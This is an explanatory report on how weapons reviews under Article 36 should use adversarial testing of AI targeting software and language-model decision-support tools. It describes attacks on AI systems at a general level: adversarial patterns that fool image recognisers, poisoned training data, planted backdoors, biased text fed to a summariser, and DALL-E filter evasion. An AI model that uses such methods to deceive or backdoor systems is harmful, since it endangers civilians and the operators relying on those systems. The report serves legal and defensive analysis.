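# Adversarial testing requirements for AI software in weapons systems

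## Background: weapons reviews, military testing and red teaming

A treaty requires more than 170 states to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would break international law. This determination is called a weapons review, and the lawyers who make it rely on test results to understand how the weapon behaves. Artificial intelligence complicates these reviews because an enemy can search for inputs that make the software fail. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs or conditions that make a system fail. AI companies use it on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but how much it can contribute to a weapons review is less settled.

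### A munition and a summariser

An army might buy a small flying munition and, separately, a program for its headquarters. An operator launches the munition towards an area of a few square kilometres. Its camera feeds an image recogniser, a program trained on labelled pictures. When the recogniser classifies a shape as a military vehicle, the munition dives on it without anyone confirming the target. The headquarters program is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It condenses drone reports, intercepted messages and informants' statements into half a page for the officer who approves strikes. The officer reads the summary, perhaps checks a source or two, and decides whether to approve a strike.

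The munition is an autonomous weapon system because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The summariser is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or describes targets or actions while a person decides. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, divides military AI in much the same way but concedes that the division is "rather crude". Both kinds are already in service. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and makes the final decision to intercept. Israel's Lavender system cross-references data to mark suspected members of Palestinian armed groups as potential targets. Human analysts then examine the names, and officers decide on the strikes. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons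 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one in Washington can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The line between software that guides a munition and software that summarises intelligence is crude, because an officer with three minutes and only the summary depends on the software almost as heavily as an operator who has released a munition. The two kinds of software fail in different ways. A munition may strike a bus, while a summariser may omit an informant's mention of a family on the second floor, leading the officer to approve the strike in good faith. Either error can result in an unintended engagement, a use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

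### The rules a weapon must be able to obey

No treaty bans or specifically regulates autonomous weapons. United Nations talks in November 2026 ended in a watered-down agreement that left open whether any future measures would bind states (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Reviewers therefore judge AI weapons under the general law of armed conflict, and four of its rules matter most.

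Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. For the munition, compliance depends on whether the recogniser can tell an army lorry from a bread van. The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers attacks that are not aimed at a specific military objective, as well as weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), put this rule at the start of a review because a weapon that cannot meet it fails regardless of its other merits.

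Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An image recogniser returns a label and a score for a vehicle, but it does not estimate who is standing beside the vehicle or how much the vehicle matters to the battle. Unless the munition carries other software to assess proportionality, people have to assess it before launch and choose the area, time and warhead accordingly.

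Those who plan and decide on attacks have a duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. For this duty, the summariser matters more than the munition, because the officer verifies the target largely by reading the model's summary.

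Commanders and operators ordinarily apply these rules to each attack. Vestner and Borgesano argue that reviewers should apply them during the weapons review when a system makes the targeting assessments itself. On that view, the munition's reviewer has to answer, perhaps years before an attack, the question about distinction that a commander would otherwise answer at the time. With the summariser, the officer still has the duty to apply the rules, and the reviewer needs to know whether an officer who relies on the summaries can still fulfil it.

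### Lawyers, testers and red teams

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to conduct these reviews. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, meaning the use for which the state designs and issues it. Some states have a standing review committee, while others assign reviews to individual officials in the defence ministry. Buchan notes that even a commander with a legal adviser can conduct a review, though probably not of complex AI. Reviewers need not be engineers, but they must understand the training process and test results well enough to draw legal conclusions from them.

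A legal review can start while the weapon is still an idea. It must be finished by the time the weapon is deployed to the armed forces, according to *Legal Review of New weapons*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross. A state that buys a weapon abroad should review it while considering the offer, and the seller's own review does not relieve the buyer of this duty, as the Lieber Institute article points out. The review produces a legal opinion, which may approve the weapon, prohibit it, or approve it with conditions, such as defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable surroundings, or constant human control. States often classify these opinions, and Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews.

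Military test and evaluation (T and E) supplies most of the facts. Engineers run developmental tests, which measure whether the components and the assembled system meet their technical requirements while the design can still change. The Air Force Test Center does much of this work for the US Air Force, and its remit includes munitions and weapon systems, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). In operational tests, which come later, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions. Separate US military agencies run these tests and judge whether the system is effective, suitable for its users, able to survive and, where relevant, lethal. For example, a developmental test of the munition might score the recogniser on 10,000 photographs, while an operational test would have an ordinary platoon use the munition in rain at the end of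 a long exercise.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions in a report (CNAS (2025)) that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Test documentation begins with a plan, either a Test and Evaluation Master Plan or a test strategy, and ends with the test reports that a legal reviewer will read. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) governs the plan.

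The Department of Defense has added rules about data for AI. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, separates four sets of examples. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test data, to themselves, because developers with access to it can, even unintentionally, build a model that does well on that data and little else. This set has no examples in common with the others and includes conditions unlike those in training.

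The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not cover generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon promised to extend it once test procedures matured. The rules therefore apply to the munition's recogniser but not to the summariser, although the summariser may influence many more strikes.

Red teaming began as a military practice. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. From the 1980s, the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set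 up formal units to challenge accepted assumptions. AI laboratories later adopted the term in a narrower sense. Majumdar and colleagues complain that an exercise once meant to question a whole plan has been reduced to finding flaws in a finished model.

AI laboratories run red teaming roughly as *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes. Staff first settle the open questions about the model and write a threat model, which states what testers assume the attacker knows, can do and can spend. They then recruit suitable testers, such as scientists, security specialists and speakers of particular languages. They choose which version of the model to test, give the testers instructions and an interface, and afterwards turn the findings into repeatable automated tests. Some red teamers write their attacks by hand, others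 use a second AI model to generate them in bulk, and many campaigns combine the two. In one campaign, testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms" got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before release.

Red teams must choose which version of a model to test, and weapons testers face a similar choice. An early model without safeguards shows what the system can do, but it is not the version people will use. Only the deployed system has every safeguard, and by then users already have it. Most of OpenAI's red teaming campaigns inform a release decision, and the company publishes a summary in a system card, a public document that accompanies a model. Government AI safety institutes also use red teaming in their assessments.

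The usual measure of a red-teaming campaign is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the system fails. If a red team makes ten attempts on each of 100 tasks, and exactly one attempt succeeds on each task, the rate is 10 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by tasks. The rate by tasks is more relevant when an attacker can easily try many times, and the rate by attempts when an attacker has only one chance.

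A red team that tests only the model can also miss the route an attacker would take. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the older practice of cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while the AI papers left out the scanning and exploitation of ordinary software. An enemy of the army in the example could attack the AI or other parts of the system. It might paint its lorries, tamper with the munition's map data, or feed a false informant's report to the summariser.

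### Why learned software strains ordinary testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI made of hand-written rules as "just software", for which standard test methods suffice. Machine learning is different because developers do not write the procedure themselves. It develops as they show a model a large number of examples and correct its errors.

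As a result, no full specification exists. Engineers can state how a fuse should behave at a given temperature and check that it does, but nobody can state, pixel by pixel, what a military vehicle looks like. The requirement has to be a score on a collection of pictures. That collection then serves as the specification, and whatever it omits, the specification omits too. Coverage is the share of the conditions and inputs a system will meet that testers have tried. It is hard to calculate when nobody can list those conditions.

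Testers also cannot read the procedure a model has learned. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and few of them have a plain meaning. If most of the army lorries in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks, the model may have learned to look for dirt tracks, and it will do well in any test where the lorries also stand on them. Training twice on the same data can also produce two different models. Buchan argues that a weapon may have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, but without a technical explanation for that record, its legal compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

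The Department of Defense guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular results. A recogniser can be retrained without any change to its casing or name, and a supplier can replace the language model behind the summariser without altering anything on the officer's screen. Somebody has to define the retest triggers, which are the changes in the software, the mission or the enemy's tactics that oblige the state to test or review again.

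An enemy makes these problems worse by causing errors deliberately. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a bus for an army lorry in one picture out of a thousand. That is a low error rate if only weather and chance cause the mistake, but an enemy who discovers what triggers it can reproduce it on every bus, and the rate then no longer predicts how often it will happen. Buchan describes someone altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. An enemy could do this to draw fire away from its own vehicles or to discredit the attacker. If the enemy instead disguises a lorry so that the munition ignores it, the army loses a target but no civilian is harmed. A red team that counts both errors in a single failure rate mixes the munition's lawfulness with its military worth, which the reviewer needs to assess separately.

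Vulnerabilities in AI models are also harder to fix than those in ordinary software, where a small code change is often enough. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, for more than a decade, but Sinha and colleagues see little progress towards classifiers that withstand them. They advise organisations to build defences around the model rather than rely on the model alone. Those defences then need testing against an adaptive adversary, one who studies the system and its defences and changes tactics in response, because a munition that withstood last year's camouflage may fail against new camouflage.

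The reviewer may have the recogniser's scores, a report on the platoon in the rain and a red team's log of successful attacks. None of these documents contains a legal conclusion, so the reviewer has to decide which results, if any, justify the state in saying that its forces can lawfully use the system against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

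## What a weapons review must establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The drafters left the key terms undefined, and lawyers still disagree about what they mean, so the evidence a test must provide depends on how lawyers interpret them.

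### The terms of Article 36

Article 36 places the duty of review on states. A company that writes targeting software for the open market has no such duty, but its home government may. Buchan argues that a government "studies" a weapon as soon as it scrutinises it to meet one of its own legal duties, for instance when considering an export licence. A fairly light review is enough while engineers explore an idea, but development usually requires a more intensive one. A weapon that passed at that stage may need only a short check before it enters service.

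A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Many states also review whole weapon systems, including any sensor or software that is critical to the attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor bought as part of a missile system, which reviewers must consider along with the missile. On that reading, the munition's image recogniser needs review because the munition cannot attack without it. "Means" of warfare includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A "method" is the general way forces use a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, rather than the tactics of a particular platoon.

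The reviewer has to apply more than the law of armed conflict. Human rights law matters if the system carries out mass surveillance, for example, and environmental law may matter too. The review does not cover whether the weapon is efficient, ethical or worth its price. Lawyers disagree about the Martens clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), the handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats the clause as a test that a weapon can fail. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this and would use the clause only to help interpret other rules. The disagreement could matter a lot for weapons that pick human targets, since such a weapon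 might offend public conscience however accurate it was.

A weapons review rarely ends in a plain pass or fail, because the reviewer must determine whether the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Poison is unlawful in all circumstances, but most weapons are unlawful only in some uses. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Because the law forbids unnecessary suffering, the reviewer should rule out its use against people and allow it only against structures or empty vehicles. A review therefore usually produces a set of conditions on the weapon's use, and a test is useful to the reviewer if it helps to set them.

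A state's determination of whether a weapon is lawful has no binding force internationally, according to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted Article 36, whom Dustin Lewis cites in the ICRC's *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*. The article requires a careful examination before a weapon enters service, but it does not guarantee that the examiner reaches the right conclusion.

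### States outside the Protocol

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, and describes reviews as Department of Defense policy. It has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states generally because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not conceded that it has a duty to conduct them.

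The case for a customary duty to review weapons looks weak. Its supporters cite the Protocol's very wide membership and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Buchan counts as an earlier version of the same obligation. But the declaration's signatories reserved the right to reach an understanding about future inventions, which is much looser than a promise to review their own weapons. Wide membership also makes a custom harder to prove, because once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that a separate custom exists. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. The states outside the Protocol that do carry out reviews decline to call them a legal duty, and few of the parties are known to carry them out at all.

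Other legal arguments support much the same duty. Lawand and colleagues reason that because a state may not use illegal weapons, it must check whether a weapon is legal before acquiring it, even if it has not joined the Protocol. A more formal argument rests on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, under which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts that this requires a review before a weapon is fielded, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply when a weapon is still being studied and covers only the law of armed conflict.

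Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, a July 2026 article on the law blog Opinio Juris, find Common Article 1 wider in other respects, because its wording is not limited to weapons, means and methods, or to the period before use. They argue that a state which fields a military AI system without assessing whether it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. On their reading, the headquarters summariser could fall within Common Article 1 even if it falls outside United States policy, under which the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems".

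### Normal or expected use

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol confines the review to the weapon's "normal or expected use". It adds that a state need not foresee or analyse all possible misuses, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully. Lawand and colleagues base their 2006 guide on this standard. They define expected use as the way forces will employ the weapon on the battlefield, including the associated doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. The same weapon may therefore pass or fail the review depending on how forces use it.

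The guide then sets out the evidence that reviewers should seek. They start with a full technical description of the weapon, the types of target it is meant for, and how it destroys or injures. They then turn to performance, which bears most directly on whether the weapon is indiscriminate. Reviewers should learn how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how often it fails, how large an area the weapon covers, and whether its foreseeable effects can be confined to the target or controlled in time and space. They also need medical evidence, such as the expected size of wounds and the likely death rate among victims, and studies of environmental damage.

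Lawand and colleagues wrote this list for weapons such as shells and bomblets, and its entry on failure rates appears next to one on the sensitivity of unexploded ordnance. The munition's explosive and the wounds it causes are familiar, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the few words about the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism. The list sets no acceptable failure rate and does not specify whether testers should measure the rate under enemy interference or on a test range without it.

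Goussac and Liivoja name four features of military AI that older review methods handle badly. First, AI is a set of techniques that armed forces apply to many jobs, so a review may have to consider law that weapons reviewers seldom touch, such as the rules on when a state may use force in self-defence. Second, developers retrain and update a system after its review. Third, reliability is harder to establish for a model than for a shell. A model is opaque, is brittle in unfamiliar conditions, and can carry errors that someone planted by tampering with its training data. Tests under normal conditions would not reveal those errors. Fourth, the state has the duty to review, but the developer has the test results and the engineers, and may withhold information to protect trade secrets or limit its liability.

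Of these four, the problem with reliability undermines the guide's method most. A reviewer who reads that a fuse fails once in 500 drops can expect roughly the same in the field. A recogniser's failure rate in testing holds only under similar conditions, and the enemy can partly control the conditions in the field.

### How much error the law tolerates

No treaty states how often a weapon may strike the wrong target, so lawyers often compare weapons with people. The law does not require a soldier to be certain that a target is lawful. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a reasonable belief, and the rules of engagement of at least two states require reasonable certainty. Some lawyers would hold software to at least the standard of a trained human operator, and to a higher one where possible.

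Comparing a model's average score with a human observer's is fair only if the two make similar mistakes. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that a human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than on a sunny day. A model may cope with the heaviest snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. Even if their average scores were the same, an enemy could cause the model's errors more easily, since it can print stickers but can't control the weather.

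Reviewers can also compare the new weapon with ones already in service. The ICRC guide does this for injuries. Reviewers have further questions to ask if a weapon harms people by means other than explosive or projectile force, or has health effects unlike those of existing lawful weapons. They could similarly compare how close the munition and an artillery shell land to their aim points. They could not compare how well the two choose targets, because a shell does not choose one.

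A second approach is to state the conditions in which the system is reliable and restrict its use to them. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer need not reject it, since commanders can receive a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it performed well. Lawand and colleagues want such conditions written into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. Under Australia's guidance, reviewers can find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to "employment considerations".

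The conditions of use can matter more than the error rate. Suppose the munition's recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and that its errors are independent. If it scans 200 civilian vehicles on the edge of a town, the chance of at least one false identification is about 18 per cent. If it scans only two in a desert, the chance is 0.2 per cent. The error rate is the same in both places, but a reviewer might reasonably approve the weapon for the desert and refuse it for the town. If the enemy marks one of the civilian cars it scans with a pattern that fools the recogniser nine times in ten, the chance of a false identification rises to at least 90 per cent in either place.

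Conditions on use also work only if soldiers can tell whether they are met. A commander can see rain and read a speedometer, but an instruction to use the munition only where nobody has altered the appearance of civilian cars would be useless to an operator who cannot recognise the alteration.

Limits on use can address some risks even when they come from the system's purpose. Israel's Where's Daddy? system tracks suspected fighters to their homes, where strikes are more likely to succeed but families are also more likely to be present. Buchan argues that the review should warn commanders of the danger of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or using a smaller munition.

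### When an enemy deceives the software

In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle whose pattern caused Google's image classifier to label it a rifle from almost any angle, with around 90 per cent certainty. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, uses this result in a fictional case in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Its opponent, Beta, has a vendor hand out patterned turtle figurines at the Friday market. The guns classify the figurines as rifles and shoot dozens of people on their way home.

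Until that Friday, Alpha's guns had a perfect record where Alpha used them. The central legal question for adversarial testing is whether the deaths count against the guns in a weapons review. If they do not, a red team's findings are largely irrelevant to the lawyer, though still useful to the commander.

A state that buys a sentry gun expects to use it against people who will try to fool it, so those attempts are part of the expected use. Armies have always tried to deceive each other with smoke, decoys and jamming, and the law generally permits such ruses. One could argue that Beta misused the weapon and that the 1987 commentary excuses reviewers from foreseeing every misuse. But the commentary's example of abuse is a precise weapon that somebody turns on the civilian population, whereas Alpha's soldiers used the guns exactly as intended.

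The writing of several lawyers supports this view. Kwik holds that whoever deploys a system must account for the enemy's foreseeable activities, and that quality assurance against deception should ideally form part of the Article 36 review. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services whom Kwik cites, derives from the ban on indiscriminate attacks a similar duty for states to keep their systems robust against known kinds of cyber interference that would make them indiscriminate. Buchan repeats the commentary's line about misuse, but also lists deception by altered appearance among the problems that technical experts must address to the reviewer's satisfaction. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval.

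No system withstands every trick, so a rule that counted every successful deception would forbid all AI weapons and perhaps most guided ones. Kwik therefore limits the state's responsibility to countermeasures that are foreseeable and identifiable. In poisoning, for example, an enemy tampers with the data that developers use to train a model. A state that recklessly approves a model built on unsafe data has probably failed in its review. The case against the state is much weaker if it took all reasonable steps to secure its data but a very sophisticated enemy still secretly installed a backdoor, a hidden trigger for later errors.

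This limit does not settle how specific the foresight must be. Alpha could hardly have predicted turtles, but it could have predicted that someone would put a misleading pattern on an ordinary object, because researchers had published the technique. Red-team testing can also change what counts as foreseeable, because once testers have fooled the guns with a printed pattern, the state can no longer call that kind of deception unforeseeable.

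The opposing view holds the deceiver responsible. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in attack fall on whoever carries out the attack, so on this view Beta attacked the villagers through Alpha's guns. Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual (2020), a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, a hacker who takes control of a weapon also takes on responsibility, depending on how much control the hacker has and for how long. The same applies to someone who interferes only partly with a weapon but intends it to strike chosen targets, strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. A person who foresees but does not intend that the interference will make the weapon indiscriminate does not become the attacker, but may still breach the general duty to take care to spare civilians.

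In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby finds a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming weapon and uses it to cause harm. If the defending state only redirects the weapon away from its intended target, which Boothby calls a "parry", and doesn't choose a new one, the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. Boothby leaves the many cases in between unresolved.

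Kwik classifies deceptions by what the enemy wants from them, and would shift responsibility to the deceiver more readily than the Oslo Manual does. Foreseeable harm would be enough, because even a careful deployer often cannot detect the deception before the weapon fires. In that case, civilians may have nobody who is both obliged and able to protect them unless the deceiver takes on an attacker's duties.

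| What the enemy wants | Example | Is it the enemy's own attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| The system fires on its own side | Poisoned training data makes friendly tanks look hostile | Yes |
| The system fires on civilians | The turtles in the market | Yes |
| The system fires at false targets, whoever suffers | A pattern makes a weapon see tanks that are not there | Yes, if the enemy could reasonably foresee the harm |
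| The system overlooks the enemy's forces | A fabric pattern hides soldiers from the recogniser | Normally no |
| The system becomes less accurate in general | Interference causes errors that the enemy cannot choose | Yes, if the enemy could reasonably foresee the harm |

The timing of the deception also affects whether it counts as an attack. An enemy who poisons training data months before a weapon enters service can seldom foresee where the errors will occur. Kwik therefore thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack than a backdoor, which the enemy can trigger at a chosen time.

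Under this framework, Beta is an attacker and probably a war criminal, but that does not mean Alpha's guns pass review. The reviewer has to decide before any attack whether the state can aim the weapon at military objectives, while responsibility for a particular attack is decided afterwards. Both states can be at fault, because under the Protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. This is why an attacker facing human shields may not carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the side that placed them there. Kwik applies the same reasoning to deception and argues that even when the deceiver counts as the attacker, the deployer must keep monitoring its systems and checking that they remain reliable enough to use.

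Supporters of the shift reply that if deceptions count against the weapon, an enemy can disarm an opponent by breaking the law. Kwik lists this among the reasons for attempting such deceptions, and Alpha does withdraw its guns after the massacre. This is a real drawback, but the law already accepts it in the case of human shields, when an attacker must sometimes let a lawful target go because the enemy has put civilians in the way.

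No treaty specifically addresses deceptions of this kind, so reviewers must reason from general rules. The stronger reading is that expected use includes the countermeasures a competent enemy could foreseeably employ, and that the deceiver's guilt does not replace the reviewer's duty. Under that reading, a test report that covers only cooperative conditions omits part of the use the reviewer must assess.

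### Decision support and general-purpose models

The summariser does not harm anyone by itself, so whether Article 36 covers it depends on how "means" is interpreted. Buchan asks whether a system directly affects a force's offensive capability and concludes that software does when it informs targeting. Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Gospel, an Israeli system that identifies buildings and other structures as targets, all qualify even though people make the final decisions, but a program that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The summariser would need a review under this test because the officer approves strikes based on its half-page summary.

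The United States uses a narrower test. A 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property, which a summary does not have. This test is easy to apply, while a broader one would cover a great deal of ordinary headquarters software that informs targeting in some way. But the narrow test also leaves a program that may shape hundreds of strikes unexamined.

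Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders also class decision-support systems as means of warfare, in a 2023 article on which Buchan repeatedly draws. In a later essay, Copeland proposes a "functional approach", in which the reviewer considers each function of the software that relates to a legal duty, such as telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, as well as whether the object is a weapon. The function that needs the closest attention in the munition is vehicle classification, while in the summariser it is the selection of what the officer reads, because the officer's duty to verify the target depends on that selection. A functional review would look for evidence of how often the summariser omits reports of civilians, and would give much less weight to how well it writes.

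This approach also suits general-purpose models, which nobody designed as weapons. An army might use one language model to draft leave rosters, translate manuals and summarise intelligence for strikes. Vestner and Borgesano argue in their Lieber Institute article that software with a civilian origin should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Buchan similarly argues that surveillance software developed for the police needs review once the state identifies a military application. It follows that the decision to use the model in targeting triggers the duty to review it, and that the review should cover only that use.

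"Normal or expected use" is hard to define for such a model. An officer may start by asking for summaries and soon ask which target to strike first, and the interface does not prevent this. The reviewer has to write down the approved task, or the tests will not correspond to any particular use.

Kwik points out that an enemy could poison a language model so that it gives biased advice, or feed it text that draws out a particular answer. The deception then causes harm only if an officer follows the advice. This raises the legal questions of whether it was reasonable for the officer to do so and whether the enemy could foresee it. Kwik leaves both questions open, but they suggest that testing the summariser alone is not enough. The reviewer also needs to know how often officers notice when a summary is wrong.

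### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and software changes all the time. Under the ICRC guide, an existing weapon counts as new if someone modifies it in a way that alters its function, or if its owner modifies it after it has passed a review. Buchan narrows this to material changes. For example, a program that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if it gains the ability to pursue intruders into theirs, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel does not. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert statement of the law on cyber operations, similarly separates "significant changes" from minor ones that don't alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano would apply that standard to AI, though they admit the boundary is hard to define in practice.

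A barrister at Pump Court Chambers advises defence manufacturers that an update can make a system legally new if it changes how the system selects or engages targets. A change in how the system is used, such as sending it to a different environment or against a different class of target, can also make it legally new, even if the code stays the same. The advice concedes that nobody has settled how much change is enough.

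Some would avoid the threshold by reviewing weapons continuously. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons from inception through service, and Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders support this. Buchan disagrees because Article 36 covers new weapons, and an unchanged weapon is not new. The dispute is sharpest over weapons that keep learning in the field, because they can change without an engineer issuing an update that could prompt a review. One proposal is for each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could learn before the next review, which in practice means limiting what it can learn. Lewis suggests in the ICRC article that reviewers also consider whether they can set thresholds at which the system must shut down or undergo another review.

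The material-change test is sound law but hard to apply to a retrained model. With the lighter drone, an engineer can explain why the change does not affect targeting. But when developers retrain the munition's recogniser on new pictures of lorries, it may keep the same average score and still become vulnerable to a pattern that did not affect the old version. The change log will not show this, so the state has to do some testing of the new version before it can decide whether the change was material and requires a review.

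The hardest case is one in which the weapon stays the same but the enemy changes, which none of the definitions of "new" clearly covers. Some experts at a 2023 meeting on reviews of autonomous weapons came close to an answer, which Buchan quotes. They wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which a weapon had passed its review, including the "threat context", to help them see when it needed another. If the munition's approval lists the kinds of camouflage and deception that testers tried, a commander who meets a new kind knows that the approval did not take it into account. Kwik argues that commanders may trust a favourable review from their own organisation but must watch for signs that the enemy has found a way to deceive the weapon.

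## Rules that already call for testing against an adversary

Since 2012, the United States has required its forces to test autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. It also comes close to requiring a record of the enemy tricks considered in each approval. Most other published rules on military AI require testing only in general terms and do not mention an enemy. The American requirement is internal Pentagon policy, but in 2026 both the president and Congress took steps to change it.

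### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every part of the department and applies from a weapon's design to its use in the field. It covers autonomous weapon systems, such as the munition, and semi-autonomous ones, such as a homing missile locked onto a particular tank. Semi-autonomous systems engage only targets that an operator has selected.

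Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The more ambitious 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries, and did not mention countermeasures in this passage. The newer standard is more realistic, since no finite set of tests can ensure that a weapon will work against an opponent who has not yet chosen a tactic. But it gives officials more discretion, because they decide how much confidence is sufficient.

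The wording on countermeasures makes it hard to defend a test in which the target vehicles sit undisguised in the open. It also lets testers ignore attacks that no enemy could carry out. A red team with full access to the munition's software might fool the recogniser by changing a few pixels after the camera has taken its picture. An enemy soldier has to work with paint, netting and plywood, so testers could reasonably give the pixel attack less weight than a painted pattern. This can change during a war, because an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition can study its software, and attacks that once needed inside access may become practical. The directive's glossary defines neither "adaptive adversaries" nor "countermeasures", so each programme has to settle these questions in its own threat model.

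The glossary defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. Under American policy, then, a sentry gun that shoots villagers because somebody handed out patterned figurines has failed, regardless of who is legally to blame. The definition settles this question for Pentagon testers, though lawyers still debate it for weapons reviews.

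The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. Weapons makers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Reviewers must match the standard of testing to the harm that an unintended engagement could cause, so a munition with a large warhead needs stronger evidence than one with a small charge. The principle is sensible, but it leaves the acceptable failure rate to people who are also under pressure to field the weapon.

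### What the testers have to do

Paragraph 2.9.b(4), the directive's most specific clause on attacks against AI, requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to design AI that is "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers have a narrower duty under Section 3, because they have to verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements".

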